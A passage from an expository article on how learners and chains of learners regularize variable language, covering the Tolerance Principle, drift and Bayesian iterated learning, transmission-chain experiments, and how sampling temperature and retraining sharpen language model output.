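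e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. If there are more exceptions than this, learners memorize the words one by one.

The formula comes from an argument about speed. Suppose a speaker who needs a past tense searches a list of verbs, starting with the most frequent, and each step takes one unit of time. Without a rule, the list must contain all N verbs. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the average search takes N/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) steps, or roughly N/ln N. With a rule, the list contains only the e exceptions, but the speaker must go through all of them before applying the rule. Since most verbs follow the rule, the average search takes nearly e steps. The rule therefore saves time only while e is below about N/ln N.

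Yang found 1,022 past-tense verbs in a large collection of speech to children. The "-ed" rule had 127 exceptions, below the limit of 147 for that many verbs. Only three of the eight verbs ending in "-ing" changed to "-ang", which left five exceptions, above the limit of 3.8.

Schuler, Yang and Newport, in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, tried the formula on an invented language with nine nouns, for which it allows at most 9/ln 9, or about 4.1, exceptions. In one version of the language, five nouns formed their plural with "ka" and four took other markers. In the other, three nouns took "ka" and six were exceptions. The "ka" nouns were the most frequent in both versions, so "ka" appeared in 75% of the plural sentences in the first and 58% in the second. Fifteen children, averaging seven and a half years old, then had to form the plurals of new nouns.

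The seven children who had learned the language with four exceptions used "ka" for 91.7% of the new nouns, and six of them used it every time. The eight who had learned the language with six exceptions used it for only 16.9% and mostly added no marker, though one used "ka" every time. Among twenty adults, the rates were 65% with four exceptions and 52% with six, not significantly different from how often they had heard it.

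The difference between the children in the two versions is very large for such a small experiment, but it doesn't show that the limit is N/ln N. Most nouns took "ka" in one version and only a minority did in the other, so children who extended a rule whenever most nouns followed it would have produced the same difference.

Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, ruled out this simpler explanation by keeping the rule in the majority. They played Russian sentences to 48 infants aged 14 months who were not learning Russian. Some sentences came in pairs that showed a consistent change of word order. Others had no changed version and counted as exceptions. With 16 examples, the limit is 5.8 exceptions. Infants who had heard five exceptions looked an average of 2.3 seconds longer during new sentences that broke the rule than during new sentences that followed it.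 For infants who had heard six, the difference was half a second, which could have been chance.

The formula predicts this result, but the evidence for a sharp limit is weak. The data were only about twice as likely under the hypothesis that the infants with five exceptions responded more strongly as under the hypothesis that the two groups responded the same. The formula is also only a rough approximation for short lists. If one calculates the average search times exactly, weighting exceptions and regular words by their numbers as Yang does, the limit for nine words is still four exceptions, but the limit for 16 words is six, the number at which the infants failed. Their behaviour therefore fits the approximate formula better than it fits the argument about speed.

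Other learners don't seem to have a threshold. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) reports that a small language model trained on similar patterns became gradually less accurate as the exceptions increased, with no significant jump at Yang's limit. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which adults' learning depended both on how many different words followed a pattern and on how often they heard each one. Under the Tolerance Principle, only the number of different words should matter. Yang doesn't regard frequency as sufficient by itself, though, and wrote in reply to a critic that the principle describes how frequency interacts with the rest of the grammar (Yang, 2023).

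The Tolerance Principle doesn't explain what Simon did, or what children do with random determiners. Each noun in the nine-noun language always took the same marker, so a child could memorize the exceptions. That isn't possible when every noun takes both markers at random. Schuler and colleagues note that children often adopt the most frequent form when the variation is random, whereas with six consistent exceptions they used the most frequent marker much less often than they had heard it.

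### What is stored and what is produced

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that adults regularize because they remember the variety in their input poorly. Adults can usually estimate the overall variety quite well, and a burden on memory makes their speech less varied only if it comes while they are speaking. The evidence on children points the same way but is thinner, and none of these experiments separates difficulty in retrieving a form from reluctance to use it. Production can't explain all the results, because the false links between nouns and markers seem to arise during learning, and the infants who heard Russian showed without speaking that they had learned a rule.

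Only a learner who has stored a rare form can use it again when speaking becomes easier. But while the form goes unsaid, the next learner hears the same thing whether or not it was stored. A child who knows both "dax" and "po" but says only "dax" gives the next learner no evidence that "po" exists. Likewise, if a language model's text is less varied than its training data only because of a low sampling temperature, the operator can restore the variety by raising it, but a new model trained on that text alone can't recover what is missing.

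## The mathematics of passing a pattern from learner to learner

Suppose a language has two words for the same thing, A and B, and its speakers use A 60% of the time. A learner hears some examples, estimates how common A is, and produces new examples. The next learner hears only those new examples. A chain of such learners can lose one of the words by chance, even if no learner prefers regularity. It can also lose one because the learners expect regularity, or because each of them slightly exaggerates the more common word's frequency when speaking. These causes work at different speeds and don't always favour the same word.

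### Losing a word by chance

A perfect matcher hears N examples, x of which are A, and from then on says A with probability x/N. This estimate is right on average, but ten draws from a 60/40 source contain exactly six As only 25% of the time. The next learner matches whatever ratio it hears, and nothing pulls later learners back towards 60%. The resulting random loss of variety is called drift, a term from population genetics.

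If p is the share of A, a convenient measure of variety is p(1 − p). Like entropy, it is highest for an even split (0.25) and zero when only one word is left. The variance of x/N is p(1 − p)/N, so if p′ is the next learner's estimate, the expected value of p′ squared is p² + p(1 − p)/N. Subtracting that from the expected value of p′, which is just p, gives the expected variety one generation later:

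E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/N)

After five generations, 59% of the variety is left if each generation learns from ten examples, and 99.5% if it learns from 1,000. Losing half the variety takes about seven generations in the first case and nearly 700 in the second. The number of examples passed from one generation to the next is called the chain's bottleneck.

Every such chain eventually settles on one word. Since the average share of A across chains never changes, A must end up as the only word in 60% of chains, and B in the other 40%.

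Drift alone can produce patterns that seem to need another explanation. According to *Words as alleles* (2010), a model with no selection between words can explain why language change follows an S-shaped curve, why some words are so much more common than others, and how a word's frequency relates to its chance of extinction. *Neutral evolution* (2011) proposes drift as the null model for language change, the explanation to rule out before looking for other causes. A chain's loss of variety is therefore weak evidence about its learners until someone has worked out how much it would have lost through drift alone.

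For people, though, the formula is only a rough baseline, because it assumes that learners produce words as if tossing a weighted coin. Ferdinand (2015), in *Inductive evolution*, found that human probability matching does not produce binomial drift. A learner who heard six As in ten words and deliberately produced exactly six would stop the drift.

### What learners expect in advance

A learner may also start with expectations. In Bayesian models, the prior is a probability distribution that describes what the learner expects before hearing any data. The learner combines it with the data to get a posterior, which describes what the learner believes afterwards. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, used a prior for θ, the true share of A, that a single number controls:

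prior probability of θ ∝ θ^(a/2 − 1) × (1 − θ)^(a/2 − 1)

This is the Beta(a/2, a/2) distribution. When a/2 is 1, the learner considers every share equally likely. Above 1, the curve has a hump in the middle, so the learner expects both words to be common. Below 1, it is U-shaped, and the learner expects speakers to use one word nearly always. After x As in N examples, the average of the posterior is:

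(x + a/2) / (N + a)

The learner behaves as if it had already heard a/2 examples of each word. If it then hears word A six times in ten, its average estimate of A's share is 55% when a/2 is 5 and 58% when a/2 is 1. The value that best fitted the people in Reali and Griffiths's word-learning experiment, 0.026, represents the strongest expectation of regularity of the three, yet it gives an estimate of 59.95%, the closest to the 60% the learner heard.

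This happens because the formula is a weighted average of the share the learner heard and one half, so it can only pull an estimate towards the middle. An experimenter who tested one generation and looked at averages could barely distinguish this learner from a perfect matcher.

A chain of such learners still becomes regular. In the version of the model that fitted people better, a learner doesn't adopt the average of its posterior but draws one value of θ from it at random. After six As in ten, that value typically falls within about 15 points of 60%, on either side. The draw adds a second dose of chance to the one from the finite sample. As a nears 0, drawing θ preserves N/(N + 1) of the variety on average, and drift preserves (N − 1)/N, so each generation keeps:

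(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) = (N − 1)/(N + 1)

For ten examples that is 82% per generation, which leaves 37% after five generations.

The prior matters mainly because it determines whether a lost word comes back. Suppose a learner hears A ten times out of ten and then produces ten examples. If a/2 is 1, B reappears at least once 48% of the time. If a/2 is 0.026, it reappears about 2% of the time. A chain of learners who expect regularity drifts by chance until only one word is left and then usually stays that way, whereas learners who expect variety keep bringing the missing word back.

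In the long run, the average variety settles at a/(1 + a) of the variety in an even split, however many examples each learner hears. That fraction is 5% when a/2 is 0.026. It is 91% when a/2 is 5, where a chain that began with only one word would become much more variable.

If the prior treats both words alike, the word that began in the majority should also eventually lose its advantage in a chain of this kind, though very slowly if a is small. When a/2 is 0.026 and each learner sees ten examples, the variety in a 60/40 language falls by about five sixths in ten generations, but half of A's original lead, averaged over many chains, remains after 130 generations.

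Learners who adopt the posterior average lose less variety than learners who draw from the posterior. Reali and Griffiths showed that a chain of learners who adopt the average is mathematically the same as genetic drift with mutation. The chain ends up near the extremes only if a is below N/(N − 1). For ten examples, that means an a/2 below about 0.56, so some learners who expect regularity would still produce chains that stay near the middle.

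Reali and Griffiths describe this as choosing the most probable hypothesis, but on the ordinary percentage scale the peak of the posterior differs from its average. After six As in ten, with a/2 at 0.026, the peak is at 62.4%. A learner who chose that peak would slightly exaggerate the majority in a single generation, so the same expectations can produce matching or sharpening, depending on how the learner turns them into an answer.

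### Convergence to the prior

The behavior of Reali and Griffiths's model is a case of a more general theorem. In *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, Griffiths and Kalish proved that if every learner has the same prior and picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer. This limit doesn't depend on the first learner's language or on how much data each learner gets.

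The proof takes a few lines. Write P(h) for the prior probability of hypothesis h, and P(d|h) for the probability that someone who holds h produces data d. Suppose that at some point in the chain, learners hold each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The probability that the next learner sees d is then P(d), the sum of P(d|h)P(h) over all hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, a learner who sees d adopts h with probability P(d|h)P(h)/P(d). Averaging over all the data that the learner might see gives:

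Σ P(d) × P(d|h)P(h)/P(d) = P(h) × Σ P(d|h) = P(h)

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data, given h, add up to one. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. A standard result about such random processes shows that the chain will converge to the prior from any starting point, provided that it can move between all the hypotheses and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period.

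Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the theorem with two languages. Suppose the languages agree about half of the objects people talk about, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and each learner hears one utterance. If the prior gives the first language a probability of 60% and the chain starts with a speaker of the second, the chance that a learner speaks the first is 36% after one generation, 50% after two and 56% after three. More data would slow the chain, because each learner would copy its teacher more reliably, but the chance would still settle at 60%.

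Under the theorem, a chain moves towards whatever its learners expect, so it can make a pattern more variable as well as sharper. These expectations, the learners' prior, don't have to be inborn. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "prior" for everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, including limited memory and what the learner knows from elsewhere. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) presents the theorem as a limit on what a culture can preserve, since rational agents who learn from each other in sequence can't sustain a language indefinitely.

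### Choosing the most probable hypothesis

The result changes if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis. In the example with two languages, half of all utterances are about objects on which the languages agree, so they don't help the learner distinguish the languages. After such an utterance, a learner who samples picks the first language 60% of the time, but a learner who takes the most probable hypothesis always picks it. With learners of the second kind, the first language ends up with a 95% share for any prior on it between 50% and 95%, because even a slight preference decides every tie.

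Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, calculated how much a weak preference for regularity can grow as a language passes from learner to learner. Their languages have four meanings, each of which belongs to one of four classes, such as types of word ending. A language is fully regular if all four meanings are in the same class. Four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, and the prior favours regularity only weakly, giving those four a combined probability of 2.3%. When each learner saw ten examples and chose the most probable language, the four regular languages made up 58% of the total in the long run. This share rose to 70% with six examples and 84% with three.

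To see why, suppose a learner has heard three of the four meanings, all in the same class, and that there are no errors. Under this prior, the chance that the fourth meaning also belongs to that class is 30%, barely above the 25% of a random guess. A learner who samples will guess that class 30% of the time, while a learner who picks the most probable language will guess it every time, because it is the most likely single answer. With a tighter bottleneck, learners hear fewer meanings and have to guess more of them.

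Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths published a fuller version in 2007. Kirby (2017) writes in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that some bias towards regularity had to exist, but that its strength made no difference to the languages that emerged. A very regular language at the end of a chain therefore doesn't show how strongly its learners preferred regularity, unless one also knows how they choose a language.

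This is the same difference as between matching and maximizing, but applied to beliefs about the whole language instead of single words. We can't tell from the theorem alone which way real learners choose. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains* (2025) treats this as an open question for each language model, since a model may answer at random according to its beliefs or always give the same answer.

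### Small exaggerations that compound

The third cause needs neither small samples nor a prior. Suppose each generation is a language model that learns the proportions in its training data exactly, and that its operator samples at a temperature of 0.8. This raises the odds of A against B to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.66 to 1, so 60% becomes 62%. The next model learns 62% and the same thing happens again. After n generations:

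odds = 1.5^(1.25^n)

Starting from a 60/40 split, the share of A reaches 78% after five generations and 98% after ten. The logarithm of the odds grows by 25% each generation, so the change is hard to notice at first and then speeds up. A 51/49 split would need 18 generations to reach 90%, compared with eight for a 60/40 split.

The table compares how much of the variety in a 60/40 split is left, on average, under each of the three processes.

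| What each generation does | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches 10 examples | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| Matches 1,000 examples | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Draws from its posterior after 10 examples (a near 0) | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| Draws from its posterior after 1,000 examples (a near 0) | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |
| Learns exactly, samples at temperature 0.8 | 98% | 73% | 9% |

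More data almost stops the loss in the first two processes but not in the third. Developers train language models on so much text that drift should hardly affect common patterns, though it can still remove something that appears only a few times. Repeated sharpening affects common patterns too, and its direction is predictable. The majority word wins in every chain, whereas under drift the minority word, B, wins in 40% of them.

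A temperature of 0.8 is realistic. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used it by default in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, where they repeatedly trained language models on model-written text. They also used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, in their case 95%. If one token had a probability of 97% and the only alternative had 3%, the sampler would never pick the alternative, and it would vanish in a single generation.

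Mixing in original data limits the sharpening. If half of each generation's training data is the original 60/40 text and half is the previous model's output, A's share settles at about 63% of the mixture and about 66% of the output. Each generation still sharpens the pattern, but the original text pulls the mixture back by an amount that grows with its distance from 60%. With less original text, the mixture settles much further from 60%, at about 80% A if a fifth of it is original and about 92% if a tenth is.

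### Learning from several teachers

People learn to talk from many others, and a model's training text may come from many earlier models. Griffiths and Kalish extended their theorem to very large populations, but only for learners who each have a single teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, analyzed learners who have several teachers.

Smith's simplest model has two grammars, each with its own typical utterance, and speakers produce the other grammar's utterance 5% of the time. The first grammar has a prior probability of 60%, and the population starts evenly divided. Learners sample a grammar from their posterior. If each learner hears 12 utterances from one teacher, the first grammar's share of the population settles at 60%, as the theorem predicts. If each hears six utterances from each of two teachers, almost everyone ends up with the first grammar.

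This happens because Smith's learners have to explain everything they hear with one grammar. Suppose a learner hears two utterances typical of the first grammar and one typical of the second. Each utterance is 19 times as likely under its own grammar as under the other, so one utterance of each type cancels out. The remaining utterance favours the first grammar by 19 to 1, although the learner heard a ratio of only 2 to 1. Each generation therefore exaggerates the majority it hears, and the more common grammar keeps spreading.

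The outcome also comes to depend on the starting mix. When learners hear three utterances, each from a randomly chosen speaker, the first grammar ends up with 98% of the population if it starts with more than about 45%. If it starts with less, the second grammar takes over, even though every learner's prior disfavours it. More data increases the winning grammar's share, the reverse of what happens in single-teacher chains of learners who pick the most probable hypothesis. In a larger version of the model, some languages that the prior favoured ended up rarer than languages it disfavoured.

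Smith and colleagues (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with learners who estimate how often people use each word. These learners had the same kind of U-shaped prior as Reali and Griffiths's (a/2 = 0.26). They heard the pooled output of two, five or ten teachers, who each produced six examples per noun. Pooling slowed the loss of variety, and with ten teachers the original proportions were still fairly well preserved after five generations.

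For perfect matchers, this follows from the drift formula. A chain that passes on six examples per generation keeps 40% of its variety after five generations, while one that pools 60 examples keeps 92%, because when one teacher happens to overuse A and another B, their errors mostly cancel. If each learner instead follows one particular teacher, as in another version of the model, each line of descent becomes regular, but the population as a whole stays mixed.

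Having several teachers can thus speed up or slow down the loss of variety, depending on whether learners look for a single grammar behind everything they hear or estimate proportions. Smith acknowledged that learners who realized their teachers might speak differently from one another could behave more as the theorem predicts.

The usual training loss is lowest when a language model matches the proportions in its data, so a model trained on text from many earlier models should be closer to the learners who estimate proportions. But combining text from many models only cancels errors that differ between them. If ten models all learned a 60/40 split between A and B and all sample at temperature 0.8, each produces A about 62% of the time, and so does their combined output.

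### Which assumptions fail

Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners know how speakers turn a language into utterances. Sampling at a low temperature breaks this assumption. A model trained on text sampled at 0.8 treats the 62% in that text as the true share, though a learner who knew the temperature could calculate the original 60%. People probably break the assumption too, since what they produce can be more regular than what they estimate they saw, as in the experiment with words and marbles. A learner who assumes that such speech matches the speaker's knowledge will overestimate how regular that knowledge is.

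Another assumption is that all learners share one prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites a study by Navarro and colleagues in which learners with different biases took turns in the same chain. Learners with stronger biases influenced the outcome more, so it didn't reflect the average learner. Guo and colleagues kept the prior constant by training a fresh copy of the same base model in every generation. A developer who instead continued training the previous generation's model would change the learner along with the data.

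The theorem also requires that a chain can always get from any hypothesis to any other. A perfect matcher who never hears B will never say it, so a chain of perfect matchers gets stuck, and where it gets stuck depends on where it started. Learners with a very small a can recover a lost word but rarely do, so the long-run result may describe a state that no real chain of them would last long enough to reach.

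Neural networks, including language models, aren't ideal Bayesian learners either. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that ignoring this difference can make iterated learning degenerate, so that models gradually forget the true distribution of their data. Guo and colleagues say that retraining models corresponds structurally to iterated learning but isn't mathematically equivalent to it.

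Finally, none of these calculations includes selection. The simplest models of drift assume that nobody copies one variant in preference to another, as *Drift, finite populations, and language change* makes explicit, and Griffiths and Kalish warn that selection could easily upset their results. Even a mild filter can overturn a majority, whereas repeated sharpening can only enlarge one that already exists. Suppose someone filters each generation's output, keeping sentences with B 10% more often than sentences with A. Each round of filtering divides the odds of A by 1.1, so ten generations reduce its share from 60% to 37%.

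## Chains of human learners in the laboratory

In a transmission chain with human learners, researchers teach one person an invented language, record what that person produces, and teach exactly that to the next person. Most of these experiments use adults, who usually reproduce simple variation in roughly the proportions they were taught when tested alone.

Reali and Griffiths first tested a single generation as a baseline for their chains. Thirty students at Berkeley watched videos of six unfamiliar objects. Each object appeared ten times, each time with one of two invented names. One object always had the same name, another had its rarer name once in ten showings, and so on up to an even split. The students then chose between the two names ten times for each object.

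On average, the 30 students used the rarer name about as often as they had met it. For names they had met one, two, three, four and five times, the averages were 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5. Overall, they used the rarer names very slightly more often than they had met them, so these averages show no sign of sharpening. Only six of the students used a single name for every object.

Another 50 students formed ten chains of five. The first person in each chain had the same lessons as before. Each later person learned from the previous person's answers, so if one person chose a name seven times out of ten, the next person saw it seven times out of ten. The researchers reshuffled the objects and names for each learner, and didn't tell anyone that later participants would learn from their answers. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had only one name.

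### Faster than drift or the fitted prior

Fifty of the 60 objects in these chains started with two names, and after four generations none had two. If every learner had been a perfect matcher, drift would have left about 33 of the 50 with two names. Reali and Griffiths's model, with the best-fitting value of a/2 (0.026), loses variety faster, but it would still have left about half of them with two names. A stronger expectation of regularity would not explain the difference, because even with a at zero, the model leaves 46% of the objects with two names.

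Part of the explanation may be that some people regularize much more than others. Under the fitted model, a person who had the original lessons would have less than one chance in 100,000 of settling on a single name for each of the six objects, yet six of the 30 students in the first experiment did so. One such person makes a whole chain regular, because later learners seldom bring back a name they have never encountered. But if a fifth of learners behaved like this and the rest followed the model, nearly a fifth of the objects would still have two names after four generations.

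Something else must have sped up these chains, most likely production, the step where people choose which names to use. The model assumes that people choose names in proportion to what they believe, but Ferdinand and colleagues found, in a very similar task, that people's choices were more regular than their estimates of what they had seen. The figure of 0.026 therefore probably reflects everything that made these chains regular, not just what people expected.

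### Coins instead of words

Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains with coin flips to test whether passing anything down a chain reduces its variety, whatever the learners expect. Each person watched ten flips and then predicted another ten. For the first person in each chain, nine of the ten flips came up the same way, because the experimenter secretly swapped an ordinary quarter for one with two heads or two tails.

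The predictions in nine of the ten chains moved towards an even split, whereas drift would have removed the rarer outcome from most of the chains. The best-fitting a/2 was 4.38, which corresponds to learners who expect both outcomes to be common.

In the tenth chain, the first person saw nine tails and a head and predicted ten tails. The next person therefore saw only tails, and the predictions stayed extreme from then on. Reali and Griffiths could account for both patterns with a two-part prior, which gives a 95% chance that the coin is very nearly fair and a 5% chance that it may strongly favour one side. Someone with this prior still thinks the coin is probably fair after seeing nine tails and a head, but is more than 90% sure that it isn't after seeing ten tails.

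This is good evidence that a chain can increase variety as well as reduce it, as the theorem about priors predicts. It is weaker evidence that language is special, because these people followed only one coin and already knew a lot about coins.

### Variation that becomes predictable

Each object in the naming experiment had its own pair of names, so the choice between them could become predictable only if one name disappeared. Smith and Wonnacott (2010), in *Eliminating unpredictable variation through iterated learning*, used a language that could become predictable without losing either marker. It had four animal nouns, one verb and two plural markers, "fip" and "tay", so "glim cow fip" meant that cows were moving. For every noun, the same marker appeared in 75% of plural sentences. Fifty students learned the language in ten chains of five, and another 15 learned the original version on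 their own.

Average use of the initially more common marker did not change reliably across the ten chains, but individual chains ended up anywhere from never using it to always using it. In nine of the ten, the fifth learner's choice of marker was completely predictable. Three of those nine languages had lost one of the markers. The other six kept both and used each with different nouns, for example "fip" for cows and pigs and "tay" for rabbits and giraffes.

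In that example, the total entropy of the markers has risen from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, so by that measure the language looks less regular. But the entropy of the marker given the noun has fallen from 0.81 bits to zero. This conditional entropy isn't enough by itself either, because it is also zero for a language that has lost a marker.

Chance accounts for some of this change. Each person produced only four plural sentences per noun, so even a perfect matcher who tracked each noun separately would have reduced the entropy given the noun to about 0.59 bits on average. The first learners in the chains reduced it to about 0.39. By the fifth generation, drift among such matchers would have made about four of the ten languages fully predictable, but Smith and Wonnacott found nine. They ran eight more chains in which each person produced three times as many sentences, which should have made drift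 much slower, but the results were the same.

Smith and Wonnacott conclude that people have a bias towards predictable markers that is too weak to see reliably in isolated learners. Of the 25 people who learned the original language, only six linked markers to nouns more closely than chance would readily explain. But chance alone would have produced about one such person, so the bias is visible in the group as a whole, even without a chain.

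### Languages too simple to use

The process that removes a redundant second plural marker can also remove distinctions that speakers need. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) began each of four chains with 27 random words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each learner studied the words for about half of the pictures but had to name all of them, and the 27 answers became the next learner's language. After ten learners, the four languages had only two, four, five and four different words left.

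The losses followed a pattern. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything that moved horizontally and "poi" anything that spiralled, while the word for a bouncing object depended on its shape. Anyone who worked out this system from half of the pictures could name the rest correctly, and some late learners reproduced their predecessor's language without error.

Such a language is easy to learn but not much use for communication. Picking out one of 27 equally likely pictures takes 4.75 bits of information, but one word from a two-word language can convey at most 1 bit. The learners thought they were copying the language, and none had set out to simplify it. One decided that "color is not important to these aliens".

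In a second experiment, the researchers changed only how they prepared the lessons. When a word named several pictures, they kept one at random and removed the others from the next learner's lessons, without telling the learners. The final languages had 16, 12, 12 and 23 words, so much ambiguity remained, but new structure also appeared. In one chain, nearly every word had three parts, which stood for colour, shape and movement. This filter is a form of selection, and it produced a different kind of language from the same kind of learners doing the same task.

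The filter was a substitute for communication, since people who use the same word for many things have trouble making themselves understood. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, replaced the filter with actual communication. As Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) describe the experiment, pairs of people used an artificial language to communicate. In some groups, new pairs then learned the language and used it themselves. In others, the same two people kept communicating for several rounds.

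Saldana, Kirby and Smith report that when new pairs kept learning the language, its words came to consist of reusable parts, each standing for one feature of the meaning. Kirby and colleagues explain this as a compromise between two demands. Learning favours languages that a few rules can summarize, and communication favours languages that keep meanings apart. A language made of reusable parts meets both demands, whereas a two-word language meets only the first. Two people who never have to teach a newcomer can communicate using words they have memorized.

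### Several teachers and real conversations

To test how a second teacher changes a chain, Smith and colleagues recruited 150 people and used a version of the "fip" and "tay" language with three nouns. In ten chains, each generation was one person, and the next learner saw that person's sentences twice. In another ten, each generation was two people, and the next pair saw both people's sentences. Everyone therefore saw the same number of sentences.

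The markers became tied to particular nouns in both kinds of chain, but more slowly with two teachers, as the researchers' model of pooled teachers had predicted. The total entropy of the markers fell at about the same rate in both, so the second teacher's effect appeared only in the entropy of the markers given the noun.

In half of the two-teacher chains, a picture of one of two aliens accompanied each sentence, and each learner then had to speak as one of the aliens. The markers did not become tied to nouns faster within each alien's speech, though they should have if each learner copied only that alien and so in effect had a single teacher. But there were only five chains of each sort, and the researchers had not told learners in advance that the aliens would matter.

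Learners sometimes take account of who says what. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* (Fehér, 2016) describes an experiment in which people heard several speakers use competing words. The learners reproduced the variation when each speaker varied, but adopted the majority's word when each speaker always used the same word and the speakers disagreed. Having several teachers may therefore preserve variation when each of them varies, and speed up its loss when each is consistent.

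The people in these chains never spoke to each other, but conversation seems to have a strong regularizing effect of its own. In experiments that Smith and colleagues review, pairs of people learned a variable language and then used it to communicate. They reused each other's recent choices and typically settled on a system with no unpredictable variation.

Imitation only partly explains why people become more regular. In experiments reported by Fehér, people who mistook a computer for a human partner also became more regular, though never completely, even though the computer used the variants in their original proportions throughout. People who knew that their partner was a computer imitated it too, but regularized much less. In a study by Perfors, people who had seen the most common ending on 60% of words used it on about 80% when asked to give the same answers as a partner they could not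 communicate with. Trying to agree with somebody can evidently make people more regular even if they get no response.

Conversation also makes regularity hard to undo. A speaker who varies between forms tends to move towards a partner who always uses one, but a consistent speaker rarely starts to vary when their partner does. So once a few people in a group become consistent, the rest should gradually follow. Teachers who talk to each other should also come to share habits, which would weaken the effect of learning from several of them.

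### Why "bread and butter" is more fixed than "radio and television"

Laboratory chains last only a few generations, but English phrases have passed through many. Morgan and Levy, in *Frequency-dependent regularization in iterated learning*, studied 594 pairs of words that people join with "and". Writers put "bread" before "butter" 99% of the time but "radio" before "television" only 63% of the time. Several general tendencies affect the order, such as putting shorter words first. Yet particular phrases can depart from or even reverse these tendencies. Words for males usually come first, for example, but people say "ladies and gentlemen".

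Morgan and Levy found that the more often a pair occurs, in either order, the more strongly writers favour one order over the other. Standard chain models don't predict this, because their long-run outcome depends on the general tendencies learners expect, and these are the same however common a phrase is. When Morgan and Levy simulated such a model, learners who heard a phrase ten times per generation ended up with about the same range of preferences as learners who heard it 500 times. Drift alone would produce the opposite pattern, because it removes variety faster from rare phrases.

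They then added a step to the model in which the simulated speaker, before talking, slightly exaggerates its estimate of how often to use each order. At the weakest setting they tried, a preference of 60% becomes about 60.6%, roughly what sampling at a temperature of 0.94 would do to a language model's output. The exaggeration is the same for every phrase, but the next learner hears too few examples of a rare phrase to notice it and relies on the general tendencies instead. When a phrase is common, the learner hears enough examples to pick up the slightly stronger preference, and then exaggerates it again.

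With suitable settings, the model reproduces the overall pattern in the 594 pairs, in which some phrases have a nearly fixed order and many others are close to an even split. It can also make a common phrase settle on the order that the general tendencies disfavour. Morgan and Levy chose the strength of the exaggeration and the strength of the prior to suit the same data, which makes the fit less impressive. But as they argue in a later summary, the model does show that common phrases can become more fixed than rare ones even if speakers treat both in the same way.

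There is little direct evidence that individual adults exaggerate in this way. Morgan and Levy cite Reali and Griffiths's experiment as showing that people use the more common name even more often than they heard it. The experiment's averages don't show that, but they don't rule it out either, since an experiment with 30 people could not detect a shift of half a percentage point.

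## How training and sampling sharpen a model's output

Children who hear a form 60% of the time sometimes use it every time, and one might expect a language model to do the same with its training text. But the pretraining loss favours matching, and a short calculation shows that this holds for any split. Suppose one word follows a phrase with probability p, and the only alternative follows with probability 1 − p. A model that gives the first word a probability of q has an average loss of:

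−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to q is zero. This happens when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p.

The loss doesn't favour errors towards regularity either. If the true split is 60/40, giving the common word a probability of 65% adds 0.008 bits to the loss, and giving it 55% adds 0.007. Both penalties are tiny, so a real model may well be a few points off in either direction.

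Training text usually comes from many authors, so the model learns their average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a perfect imitator of several experts therefore can't beat the best of them, assuming unlimited data and experts who contribute equally in every situation. The model copies the experts' mistakes and good choices at the rates they occur in the data. If three players would score 50, 60 and 70 on some task, a model that copies their average mix of choices scores 60.

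If a model's output is much sharper than its training text, the most likely causes are therefore its training after pretraining and how its operator samples from it.

### Sampling

Low temperatures and nucleus sampling both favour likely tokens, but not necessarily likely sentences. Suppose a model starts a reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. It has ten equally likely ways to continue after "Yes", but only one after "No". The most likely full reply therefore starts with "No", at 40%, since each "Yes" reply has a probability of 6%.

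If the operator sets the temperature to 0.5 in the usual way, token by token, "Yes" rises to 69%. If the operator could instead apply the same temperature to whole replies, "No" would rise to 82%. The option that counts as the majority, and therefore gains, depends on whether the temperature is applied to tokens or to whole replies.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a token-by-token shortcut for sharpening whole responses. Finding the most likely response exactly is intractable in the worst case, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

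### Models that outplay their teachers

Sharpening can also make a model better than its teachers. For example, five chess players might each be an expert in a different one of five equally common kinds of position. Each always finds the best move in their own kind, but in the other kinds they choose at random among ten moves, including the best one. Each player finds the best move 28% of the time, and so does a model that imitates all five perfectly. In every position, the model gives the best move a probability of 28% and each of the nine others 8%. It plays the best move 58% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost always at a temperature near zero.

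Low-temperature sampling works here like a majority vote, because the players' errors are spread over many moves while their good choices agree. Similarly, Simon got the sign for an airplane right much more often than his parents did.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the next move from the text of earlier moves, without giving them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and others on games by players rated up to 1,300 or 1,500. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

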